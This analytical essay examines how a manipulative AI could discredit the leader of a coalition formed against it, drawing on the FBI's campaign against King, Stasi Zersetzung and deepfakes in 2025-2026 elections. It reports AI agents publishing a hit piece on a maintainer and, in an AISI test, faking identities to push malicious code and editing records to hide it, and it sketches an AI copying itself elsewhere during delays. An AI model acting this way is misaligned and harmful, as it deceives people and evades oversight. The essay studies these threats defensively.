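A channel for exchanging information about AI incidents could still matter a great deal. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure from an American server, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. A manipulative AI would gain from confusion about who was responsible. But such a channel falls far short of a common effort. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

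The cooperation also depends on the personal rapport between Trump and Xi, so it may not survive a change of president. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and the constitution prevents him from winning another term.

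### Didn't COVID-19 show that shared danger fails to unite states?

COVID-19 threatened every country at once, but governments often responded separately. They restricted exports of medical supplies, and rich countries bought vaccine doses well beyond their immediate needs. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, planned to deliver about two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO).

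UN Secretary-General António Guterres did no better as a unifying figure. In March 2020 he called for a global ceasefire so that countries could fight the virus instead. The Security Council took until July to back him, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether the resolution should mention the WHO. A disputed danger from a profitable technology might unite the two countries even less than a visible disease did.

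One reply is that governments could partly protect their own people from the virus by acting alone, such as by closing borders or buying vaccines first. Protecting them alone may be impossible with an AI that can run on servers anywhere, so governments would have more reason to want a joint response. But they would also be more vulnerable to a partner that cheats for the same reason, and a government that expects cheating may not bother to join. Rulers may also care more about an AI that threatens their own power than about a disease that mostly kills other people. Xi's remarks on human control are consistent with this, though he has other reasons to make them.

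The pandemic record is also less bleak than sceptics suggest. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let laboratories elsewhere start work on vaccines within days. Cologna and colleagues cite evidence that societies with high trust in scientists coped better because their citizens were more willing to follow health measures. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation.

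Smallpox is a better precedent for rivals working together. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, during the Cold War, and later supplied much of the vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the WHO's intensified programme from 1966, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a shared leader for a narrow technical job that required neither to give up a weapon or an industry. A coalition that had to switch off profitable AI systems would ask much more of its members.

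## How could an AI turn people against a leader without forging evidence?

A leader whom many countries agreed to follow would give a manipulative AI a single person to attack. The AI could do a lot of damage without forging recordings or documents, by using an old decision, a private affair or a friendship that looks bad from outside. The evidence on such attacks comes mostly from official records of two covert government campaigns and from two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) put pressure on volunteer programmers. None of it involves an AI attacking a political leader.

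### The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI feared King partly because people might unite behind him. According to the King Institute's *Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, the bureau included him in a covert programme in August 1967 because it thought he could become a "messiah" for black nationalists if he gave up nonviolence.

The FBI had been working against King for years by then, mostly over supposed Communist influence. But in April 1962 its Atlanta office reported that Communists had no significant influence on King, and in August 1963 specialists at headquarters concluded that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence Black Americans. The director, J. Edgar Hoover, rebuked the specialists, and they promptly reversed themselves. These details come from a House of Representatives inquiry, available from the National Archives as *Findings on MLK Assassination*.

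In December 1963, FBI officials met to discuss "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". Less than two weeks later, William Sullivan, who ran the domestic intelligence division, approved a proposal to consider promoting a new leader for Black Americans once King had been discredited. No replacement took King's position. Discrediting a movement's leader removes its focal point, and an attacker with a replacement ready might also get to choose the next leader.

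The FBI bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and tapped his phones, and collecting embarrassing personal material became a major aim of the surveillance. In November 1964, someone at the FBI sent him a tape with an anonymous letter implying that he should kill himself. The chapter headings of the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, from a 1970s Senate inquiry, also list attempts to leak recordings to reporters.

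Some of the material the FBI used against King was already public. On 28 March 1968, a march King led in Memphis turned violent. The same day, the FBI outlined an editorial that blamed him and suggested that Memphis was a prelude to worse violence in Washington, where he planned another march. Two days later, the St. Louis Globe-Democrat published an editorial with the same argument and some nearly identical wording. Readers had no way of knowing that the FBI had supplied this interpretation of a real event.

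In 1967 there were rumours that King and the anti-war activist Benjamin Spock might run for president. The King Institute reports that the FBI considered a new operation against the two men but decided it would work better after they had announced their candidacy. An AI might likewise hold back damaging material until a coalition had committed to a leader and could no longer replace her easily.

Official inquiries reached different conclusions about what the campaign achieved. The Senate committee called the campaign's impact on the civil rights movement "unquestionable". The House committee thought it hard to determine how much the FBI had added to the controversy around King, who would have been controversial anyway. *The Canonization of Martin Luther King Jr* (McDonald, 2015) cites a Gallup poll from August 1966 in which 33 per cent of Americans viewed King favourably and 63 per cent unfavourably,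 but the poll doesn't show how much of this was due to the FBI and how much to opposition to his aims.

The campaign didn't stop King from leading. He accepted the Nobel Peace Prize weeks after the FBI sent the tape, and he was still organising marches when he was killed in April 1968. By 2011 his favourable rating was 94 per cent. But a recovery decades later wouldn't help a coalition that needs its leader to have a good reputation during the contest.

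### Searching a leader's past

The campaign against King took years of surveillance, many agents and friendly editors. An AI agent needs much less time and help to search someone's public record and write a hostile story about it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then searched his past work and personal information and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and fear of competition. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts that the article left out context and presented invented details as fact. But the article started from something true, since Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI submitted it.

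Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Commenters were more likely to side with it where someone had linked to its article rather than to his reply. His figure is an impression based only on people who chose to comment, some of whom may already have disliked Matplotlib's policy. It still suggests that an article by an unknown author can win over a noticeable minority.

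Whether the agent acted alone is less certain. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. He said he had sent the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had not read the article before it appeared. One line of his statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but none to attack anyone. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Outsiders can't check the operator's account because the only available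 logs cover the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

An attack like this needs a record to search and readers who won't check the claims. It is weaker when the target can reply in the same place, or when the readers know the target personally. Inventing details is also risky for the attacker, since one provable falsehood gives people a reason to doubt the rest. But even professionals can fail to check. The Shamblog reports that the news site Ars Technica's coverage of the affair contained quotations that an AI had made up.

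### A different story for each faction

The FBI gave different audiences different reasons to abandon King. It briefed government officials on his private life and his advisers' alleged Communist ties, tried to turn donors and church leaders against him, and tried to create ill feeling between him and his wife.

A coalition of rivals gives an AI more openings. Suppose it has five members, and a story tailored to each has a 20 per cent chance of making that member reject the leader. If they decide independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one rejects her but only about a 6 per cent chance that three or more do. A coalition that lets any member veto the leader is therefore much easier to break than one that decides by majority. Real members also watch one another, so one departure could lead to others.

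To tailor stories about a leader to each member of a coalition, an attacker must know what each member fears. An AI that helps people in many countries with their work could learn much of this. The method fails if members compare stories. For example, an AI might tell American officials that a leader favours China and Chinese officials that she favours America. If the two governments talked, they would notice the contradiction and might ask who was behind it. But governments seldom share private doubts with rivals. True stories are also safer for the attacker than false ones, because a leader who has spent a career negotiating with both sides will have made real concessions to each.

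### Simulated public anger

Fake accounts can make a few complaints look like a popular revolt. Suppose, for illustration, that people see a 5 per cent chance that a leader has taken bribes, and that a complaint is twice as likely to appear if she has. Five complaints from unconnected people should raise that estimate to about 63 per cent. If one author wrote all five, they should raise it only to about 10 per cent, the same as a single complaint. Readers who can't tell that the complaints share an author will greatly overestimate the chance that she took bribes.

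Simulated anger can also influence people who still support the leader. As in Myerson's game between two groups, people may stop following a leader if they believe everyone else has deserted her, even if their own opinion of her hasn't changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an AI agent using fake identities on a small scale in July 2026. During a hacking exercise that AISI was using to test AI models, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies no real-world harm.

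AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Most of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

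Agents in the same exercise cooperated to some extent without any plan from AISI. One left public messages offering to work with others on the task, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This shows that agents can share false identities, but it doesn't measure how well a large group of them would persuade the public.

Other evidence on coordinated accounts also shows more clearly that they exist than what they achieve. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that used AI to run fake profiles on X. It identified nearly 1,000 accounts, but that number is little guide to how many people changed their minds.

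Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion by secretly posting AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. Their draft reported that these comments succeeded several times as often as human ones. They dropped plans to publish after people protested in 2025 that the forum's users had not consented to take part. The experiment tested arguments separately, so it did not measure the effect of many accounts appearing to agree.

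It can also be hard to tell which accounts an AI runs. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a site where people let their AI agents post.

Simulating anger requires accounts that pass as separate people, and it works best where nobody measures opinion in any other way. It fails where a decision depends on other evidence. The maintainer, for example, could judge the code itself, however many people seemed to want it. A coalition leader's popularity is harder to check, but a properly sampled survey or a vote among verified members would show whether real people shared the anger expressed online.

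### Setting allies against one another

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, systematically damaged people's relationships. In the 1970s the West was watching the country more closely, and its rulers wanted repression to look less brutal without giving it up, according to *Zersetzung* (2025) by LAkD, a Brandenburg state office that deals with the dictatorship's legacy. The Stasi's Directive 1/76 therefore called for more use of *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), covert measures meant to create and widen differences among opponents. Officers used them mainly when an arrest would have been politically awkward.

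The Stasi's Directive 1/76 recommended ruining a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable information with believable false claims that could not be refuted. People who confirmed the true part would be more inclined to believe the rest. Stasi-Mediathek's *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76*, the Stasi archive's page on the directive, also describes how officers arranged failures at work and in social life to destroy a target's confidence. Inside groups, they tried to create envy, rivalry and mutual suspicion. They could also have members banned from their professions, called up for military service or expelled from the country. The targets included peace, environmental and human rights groups, active Christians and people who had applied to leave the country.

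The Stasi needed detailed written plans for this, and the minister or his deputy had to approve operations against groups or prominent people. It also needed close knowledge of who trusted whom. An AI that read a coalition's messages might have that knowledge without recruiting informers. It could then forward a genuine but unkind remark to the person it was about, or let one ally learn of a private meeting between two others. The Stasi's remaining methods would be harder for an AI to copy because they relied on a state's control over jobs and borders.

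The directive is good evidence of what the Stasi intended, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved. *Zersetzung* did serious harm to individuals, and the writer Jürgen Fuchs, himself a target, called it "quiet terror". It may also have kept opposition groups small, though nobody can know how large they would otherwise have become. Still, new opposition groups formed openly in September 1989, hundreds of thousands of people joined the protests that autumn, and the ruling party lost power within months. Large crowds are harder to break up this way than a circle of friends, since most people in them don't need to trust one another personally. A coalition's leaders are more vulnerable than a crowd because they do need that trust, and there may be only a dozen of them.

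Allies can protect themselves a little by agreeing to take a damaging remark straight to the person who supposedly made it. This works poorly when the remark is real, because the person may have to admit having said it.

### Are compromise figures easier to discredit?

A compromise leader often has ties to the old order that give each faction a true grievance. Critics could point to Anwar's imprisonment under Mahathir, Aylwin's stance on the 1973 coup, or a former AI executive's role in building the technology. An attacker would only need to remind each faction of its grievance, without inventing anything.

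But repeating a leader's known faults tells people nothing new. Mahathir's partners knew what he had done when they chose him, and Aylwin's past didn't prevent him from winning. Time can also make a leader's past matter less, as it probably did for Kibaki between 1992 and 2002. However, these men all won, so the examples leave out any candidates whose past ruled them out early.

The reassurance is also weaker across borders. A scandal that everyone in one country forgave long ago may be new to voters in another. Old faults can matter again when a leader seems to be repeating them. Mahathir's history with Anwar mattered more once people began to doubt that the promised handover would happen.

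A complete newcomer would have fewer known faults, but anything an attacker found would be news. The best protection may be for candidates to disclose their records to every member before the coalition chooses a leader, so that nobody can save the material for later. Disclosure protects a leader only against attacks based on things she has really done. Even if King had disclosed everything about his advisers, Hoover would still have called him a Communist's tool, since Hoover had already dismissed his own specialists' findings.

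## Can forged recordings and documents bring down a coalition's leader?

A leader who has disclosed her whole record can still face forged evidence of things she never did. AI has made it cheap to produce such evidence as synthetic media, which are video, audio, images or documents that AI has generated or altered. Most of what researchers know about how synthetic media affect politicians comes from election campaigns in 2025 and 2026, in which the targets were chosen by people rather than by an AI with its own aims. Surveys and a few experiments add a little.

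### Four uses of a forgery

Forgeries in recent campaigns have done at least four different jobs:

- **Inventing a scandal.** Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, describe a forged email that tied Ágnes Forsthoffer, a Hungarian opposition politician, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.
- **Announcing a false withdrawal.** In October 2025 a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, a candidate for president of Ireland, giving up her campaign.
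- **Faking a secret deal with the enemy.** An activist was shot in Bangladesh, and three days later an AI-made image showed a student leader having tea with the alleged gunman, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026).
- **Faking a private insult to an ally.** A post that circulated in Nepal in January 2026 used the name of Balendra Shah, Kathmandu's mayor, to abuse Kulman Ghising, a politician who had recently been his partner. Dudraj (2026), in *'Fake' status in Balendra's name*, examines it.

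A candidate can disprove a false report that she has withdrawn by appearing in public, but a leader accused of a secret deal has no similar way to clear herself, because a guilty leader would deny it too. The only other witnesses are the enemies she supposedly dealt with, and her allies have no reason to believe them.

A single party can often survive a forged story about its leader, because its members share a name, funds and seats that they would all lose if the party fell apart. Coalition partners have their own parties or governments to return to, and they joined because of promises that may be impossible to enforce. A forged deal or insult makes those promises look false.

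In the earlier example, party B should stand aside for party A if it thinks A is more than about 42 per cent likely to keep its word. Suppose B puts the chance at 60 per cent, then receives a recording in which A's leader offers B's ministry to somebody else. B thinks there was a 10 per cent chance that an enemy would forge such a recording, whatever A intended, and a 20 per cent chance that a genuine one would leak if A were cheating. B's estimate that A will keep its word should fall to about 35 per cent, so B should run its own candidate, even though on these numbers the recording is slightly more likely to be fake than genuine. A forgery can therefore break up a coalition even when its recipients suspect it's fake.

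A forged insult affects an ally's supporters as much as the ally herself. She may accept a denial in private, but if her supporters have heard the clip, they may punish her for staying. The clip also gives an ally who already wanted to leave an excuse to go.

Neither forgery needs a large audience. An AI could send the recording to one party leader or foreign minister, and fact-checkers who watch social media would never see it.

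### Hungary, April 2026

Péter Magyar broke with Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, in 2024 and took over a little-known party, Tisza. He led it to victory in the election of 12 April 2026, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. With over 98 per cent of the vote counted, DW reported 138 of the 199 seats for Tisza and 55 for Fidesz. Postal votes, votes from foreign missions and transferred votes changed the totals to 141 and 52, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Both counts gave Tisza more than the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority. XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026) reports that Tisza won 53 per cent of the final list vote and Fidesz 39 per cent. It puts Fidesz's share of the postal votes at 84 per cent, so Tisza's three extra seats presumably came from the other late ballots.

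Fidesz and its allies used AI throughout the campaign. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing that draws on work by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, describes a video from Fidesz's Budapest branch in which a Hungarian soldier is executed while his daughter waits for him at home. In another video, made by a group allied with Fidesz, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, telephones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Orbán's Facebook page shared it. The call crudely fakes a secret deal, and Lakmusz thought most viewers would recognise both videos as AI. A more realistic video, from Fidesz's campaign director in October 2025, showed Magyar saying things about pensions that he had never said.

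Simple editing may have deceived more people than AI did. A Tisza politician said that the situation did not call for compulsory military service, and Fidesz's youth wing cut off the beginning of his sentence so that he seemed to want it. An official pamphlet for pensioners then repeated the false quotation.

The campaign also included at least two forged documents. In summer 2025 several outlets, including the government-aligned news site Index, reported on a memorandum proposing higher taxes, supposedly from Tisza's "economic cabinet", which did not exist. Telex's *Orbán announces national consultation on Tisza's supposed "leaked tax plans"* (2025) reports that Orbán decided to consult the whole country about the plan.

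In November, Index published a document of hundreds of pages that it presented as Tisza's detailed economic programme. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a researcher at the European University Institute, told Desmarais (2026, *‘Fabricating proof’*) that Orbán's party had created a fake platform, which included taxes on cats and dogs, and leaked it to Index. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, say the programme was written by AI. They add that every household received a tabloid about it, despite a court ruling that the claims were false.

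The courts were slow to help Tisza. In September 2025 a court refused to order a correction of the story about the memorandum because it considered the story opinion. An appeal court overturned that decision in December, and the correction order followed in January, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*. Index corrected its story about the longer programme only after Magyar had won. He complained that the correction was in small print at the bottom of the page, while the original had been on the front page for days, Daily News Hungary reports.

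Magyar survived these attacks, but he did not have to hold rival parties together. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the advocacy group D-Hub, he largely bypassed the old opposition parties, and several of them chose not to run. He had no partner that could leave over a forged recording, so we can learn from Hungary whether forgeries turn voters against a leader, but little about whether they turn allies against one.

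### Why did Magyar win anyway?

Economic discontent is the simplest explanation for Orbán's defeat. Hungary had a stagnant economy, high inflation and failing public services. In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), Ágnes Urbán, who directs a media research group, says that forecasts based on economic data had performed well and that researchers may have overestimated the power of propaganda. But Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, point out that the government had managed to blame others for the same problems in three earlier elections. Economic discontent may not have been enough to defeat Orbán without a credible challenger.

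Magyar also campaigned locally. *Breaking the Spell* reports that he visited more than 700 towns and villages and that Tisza had more than 2,500 local groups. It is plausible that people who have met a candidate, or whose neighbour works for him, can compare a forgery with what they know of him, but nobody has measured this. D-Hub also has an interest in the idea, because it promotes this kind of organising.

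Many voters had also stopped trusting the government's messages. Péter Krekó, who heads the research institute Political Capital, traces the change to a 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up child abuse. He told Teczár that campaign techniques from four or eight years earlier no longer worked. Urbán thinks the propaganda even drove some of its opponents, especially young people, into politics. She blames Fidesz for using AI too early and too crudely, with images such as one of a German politician leading Magyar on a leash.

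Fidesz also had fewer ways to spread its videos because Meta and Google had stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union in autumn 2025. Fidesz and its allies often got around the ban, but the total volume of advertisements fell. Urbán says it is hard to overestimate how much this mattered. An AI that could run its own accounts or send messages directly might not need advertisements.

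These explanations overlap, and one election can't separate them. Fülöp and Teczár, who work for Lakmusz, argue that nobody can prove that disinformation, or its failure, decided an election, because people also vote on their finances, the candidates and much else. A survey in June 2025, before the forged memorandum appeared, found that Hungarians already considered Magyar a more competent potential prime minister than Orbán. The forgeries were aimed at a man who was already ahead, and he may have lost votes because of them and still won.

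### Magyar's warnings

Magyar repeatedly used prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or tactic before they meet it. On 10 March 2026, for example, he said that Fidesz had prepared 14 AI-made videos to discredit the Tisza candidate and the candidate's family, and that fake accounts would spread them, according to European Pravda's *Magyar reveals details of Orbán's disinformation campaign* (2026). Journalists and security experts gave similar warnings about Russia.

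Demeny and Krekó believe this worked because voters were expecting the attacks. They report that the share of Hungarians who saw a threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent a year later. In another survey, 62 per cent rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war. These results fit their account but don't isolate the effect of a warning. People may simply have grown used to the war in Ukraine, which was four years old by 2026.

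The evidence that prebunking worked in Hungary is a plausible account from informed observers, but the candidate won for several reasons at once and there was no unwarned group for comparison. A proper test would warn a random half of a group, show everyone the same forgery and then compare what the two halves thought of its target.

There is still a good argument for warning allies in advance. In the example with the recording, B left because it thought forgeries were fairly rare. Suppose B is warned that the AI will forge such a recording 80 per cent of the time, whatever A intends. B then learns almost nothing from the recording, so its estimate falls only from 60 to 59 per cent and it stays. But B would stay even if the recording were genuine, so the warning also protects a leader who really is cheating.

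Magyar had worked inside the system he was fighting, and some of his warnings drew on leaks and insider information. A coalition against an AI might lack this advantage, because the AI's plans might not leak. The coalition could still warn its members about kinds of forgery, such as a recording of a secret deal on the eve of a summit, without knowing what the next forgery would contain.

### Ireland, Nepal and Texas

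The Connolly video imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. A fake newsreader announced her withdrawal, a fake Connolly confirmed it with regret, and a fake correspondent added that Friday's election was off and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically. The head of Ireland's electoral commission said that his staff had caught the video within minutes, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that it drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook in the 12 hours or so before Meta removed it, on the Wednesday before the vote.

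Connolly won with 63 per cent. Krekó and colleagues write that the video caused significant confusion but don't say how many people it confused. The electoral commission surveyed the same 1,312 people at three points in the campaign, and the second round included the days just before and after the video appeared. Its summary, Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), gives no estimate of the video's effect. A poll the week before had put Connolly on 38 per cent and Humphreys on 20, so even a sizeable effect might not have changed the winner.

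In December 2025, a short fake video in Nepal showed three popular politicians, Shah, Ghising and Rastriya Swatantra Party leader Rabi Lamichhane, walking together. They had not met, but the clip set off talk of an alliance, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI deepfakes threaten Nepal’s upcoming March 5th election* (2026). Kantipur's *The growing use of AI in politics* (2025) traces the clip to the page of a politician in Lamichhane's party. A week after Kantipur's article, Shah and Lamichhane announced a real alliance, as AFP's *New alliance vows to address youth demands in Nepal polls* (2025) reports. Forgers may therefore want to create a coalition as well as to break one, though there is no evidence that the clip influenced the talks.

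Unity with Ghising didn't last, and Ratopati's *Collapse of Alternative Political Alliance* attributes the split to ideology. The fake insult in Shah's name spread after the agreement had broken down, so it can't have been the cause, though it may have made reconciliation harder. Another forgery was a recording of the party's vice-chairman, Swarnim Wagle, talking to India's prime minister, which suggested secret dealings with a powerful neighbour. Newschecker's *Viral video of Gagan Thapa’s appeal to vote for Balen is AI-generated* (2026) identified a fake video in which Gagan Thapa, who leads the rival Nepali Congress, asked people to vote for Shah. Early results in March had Shah and Lamichhane's party heading for victory, according to DW (2026). As in Hungary, forgeries didn't stop a popular challenger, and nobody measured how they affected his support.

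The American case combined real words with fake footage. In 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-made video of James Talarico, a Texas state legislator running for the US Senate. It showed him smiling in front of a Texas flag and reciting social media posts he had written years earlier. The committee defended the video by saying that the words were his own, according to *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But he had never spoken them on camera, and the video made it look as if he were now reciting his old posts with pleasure.

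Another Texas advertisement, presented as satire, faked a secret deal between Senator John Cornyn and a Democrat. It showed them dancing while a narrator said that in private they were "perfectly in step". Strategists told Reuters that such advertisements seemed to work, but the strategists make their living from campaigns and offered no measurements.

### Can people spot a forgery, and does it help?

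Many people say they have trouble telling forgeries from real recordings. Political Capital interviewed 1,000 Hungarian adults by telephone in late March 2026. Among those who had come across deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of a person), 52 per cent had been unsure whether a video was authentic, and 37 per cent had at some point believed that manipulated content was real. The true figure for those fooled is probably higher than 37 per cent, because people who never found out couldn't report it. Respondents also rated their own ability to spot fakes well above other people's.

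Experiments can provide better evidence than surveys because the researchers know which videos are fake. Reuters cites a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications* which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. This supports the general worry about forgeries, but is little help in judging how large the effect is or how long it lasts. The study also concerns ordinary viewers. A party leader who receives a forged recording knows the supposed speaker and has advisers, which should help her spot the forgery. But she also has more reason to fear betrayal, which may make her more likely to believe it.

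Labels look like a weak remedy. The Talarico video had the words "AI generated" in small type in a corner. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false advertisements from persuading voters. One possible reason is that viewers who see a label still have to work out which parts of the video are untrue. Recognising a fake may not cancel its emotional effect either. Fülöp and Teczár think the images of the executed soldier stayed with viewers who knew they were AI-generated.

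Most forgeries have no label. Researchers at ISD, which studies online disinformation, found labels on only 14 per cent of the AI-made posts they examined from the Irish campaign, according to RTÉ. Twenty-eight American states have laws on AI in political advertising, but most require disclosure rather than ban it. Many of the laws apply only to campaigns, so they would not cover an anonymous account, let alone an AI that ignored the law.

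Another weakness of corrections is that they may not reach the people who saw the forgery. Someone who reads a front page may never see a correction in small print at the bottom of a later one. In Hungary, 90 per cent of respondents considered the use of AI-generated or manipulated content in politics entirely unacceptable, so exposing the forger might do them more damage than correcting the forgery would, but only if people can tell who made it.

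### A few hours may be enough

Whether a forgery does lasting harm depends on what people do before they learn the truth. A voter who believes a fake tax plan in November has until April to learn that it was fake, but someone who stays home because they believed a fake video about the election being cancelled can't vote the next day. The Connolly video appeared two days before the poll, which left time for her to condemn it and for broadcasters to report that it was fake. If it had appeared on the morning of the vote, those 12 hours would have covered most of polling day.

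Coalitions make many of their decisions against a deadline, so a forgery can work even if it is exposed soon afterward. In the Philippines, Aquino and Laurel reached their agreement with little more than an hour left for nominations. If Laurel had received a forged recording in that hour of Aquino mocking him, he might well have filed his own papers, and learning the truth that evening would not have undone the filing. A summit at which governments agree to shut down an AI simultaneously has the same weakness. In the game between two groups, a member that becomes a little less sure of its partner holds back.

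Members could agree in advance that no one may leave the coalition within a day of receiving damaging material, or that anyone who does may return without penalty. Either rule would give them time to speak to the supposed author and compare what they had received. But if each forgery caused a day's delay, the AI could send another the next morning and use the time to copy itself elsewhere. If the members allowed only one delay, the AI would do best to save its most convincing forgery until they had used that delay.

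## Who gains when any real recording can be called fake?

Forgeries also help people who really did what a recording shows, because those people can call the recording fake. The evidence on how well this works comes from survey experiments and a few public disputes. None of it involves an AI with its own aims or a coalition of governments.

### A dividend for the guilty

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) argue that as people learn how convincing forgeries can be, they become readier to doubt genuine recordings too. A guilty person caught on tape can then benefit by calling the recording fake, which Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend. They point out that this benefit grows as the public learns more about forgery, so a campaign of warnings like Magyar's also helps liars.

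An example with invented numbers shows how large the benefit could be. Out of 1,000 leaders, 200 have made a secret deal with a manipulative AI. Real recordings of the deal surface for half of them. Forged recordings surface for 1 per cent of the 800 innocent leaders if forgery is hard, and for 25 per cent if it is easy.

| | Forgery is hard | Forgery is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty leaders with a recording | 100 | 100 |
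| Innocent leaders with a recording | 8 | 200 |
| Chance that a leader with a recording is guilty | 93% | 33% |
| Chance that a leader without one is guilty | 11% | 14% |

Easy forgery protects a guilty leader, because people who see the same genuine recording now think there is only a 33 per cent chance she is guilty. A forgery still hurts an innocent leader, because it makes people think the chance she is guilty is 33 per cent, up from 20 per cent. Even leaders with no recording against them look slightly worse, because fewer innocent leaders now have a clean record.

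### Does crying "fake" work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people watched a video of the remarks while others read a transcript. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

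The table shows how much each response raised support for the politician, compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.

| Response | Written report, combined result | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

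In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false claim that the story was misinformation, 32 to 34 per cent said so. The claims even won over some supporters of the other party.

It is less clear that claiming misinformation works better than an ordinary false denial. In one experiment, such claims raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but their advantage over a denial was small enough to be chance. The claims also didn't consistently change what people believed. In the last experiment, 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation thought the politician had really made the remarks, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw no response. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no clear change. Some people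 may have supported a politician they still thought was guilty.

The results for video are reassuring, but both experiments came before realistic AI video was widely available. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in 2021 to 8 per cent by late 2022. The team suggested in a piece for Brookings that false claims of deepfakes might become more effective as awareness grows.

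A newer experiment did find a benefit with video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*) showed 182 people in a German-language sample, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after the apology. The other politician's ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

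Those gaps are large, but they may come as much from the apology lowering the ratings as from the lie raising them, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work. The experiment had no group that saw the video without a response, so it is better evidence that lying beats apologizing than that lying beats saying nothing. Participants who read the false claim were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings.

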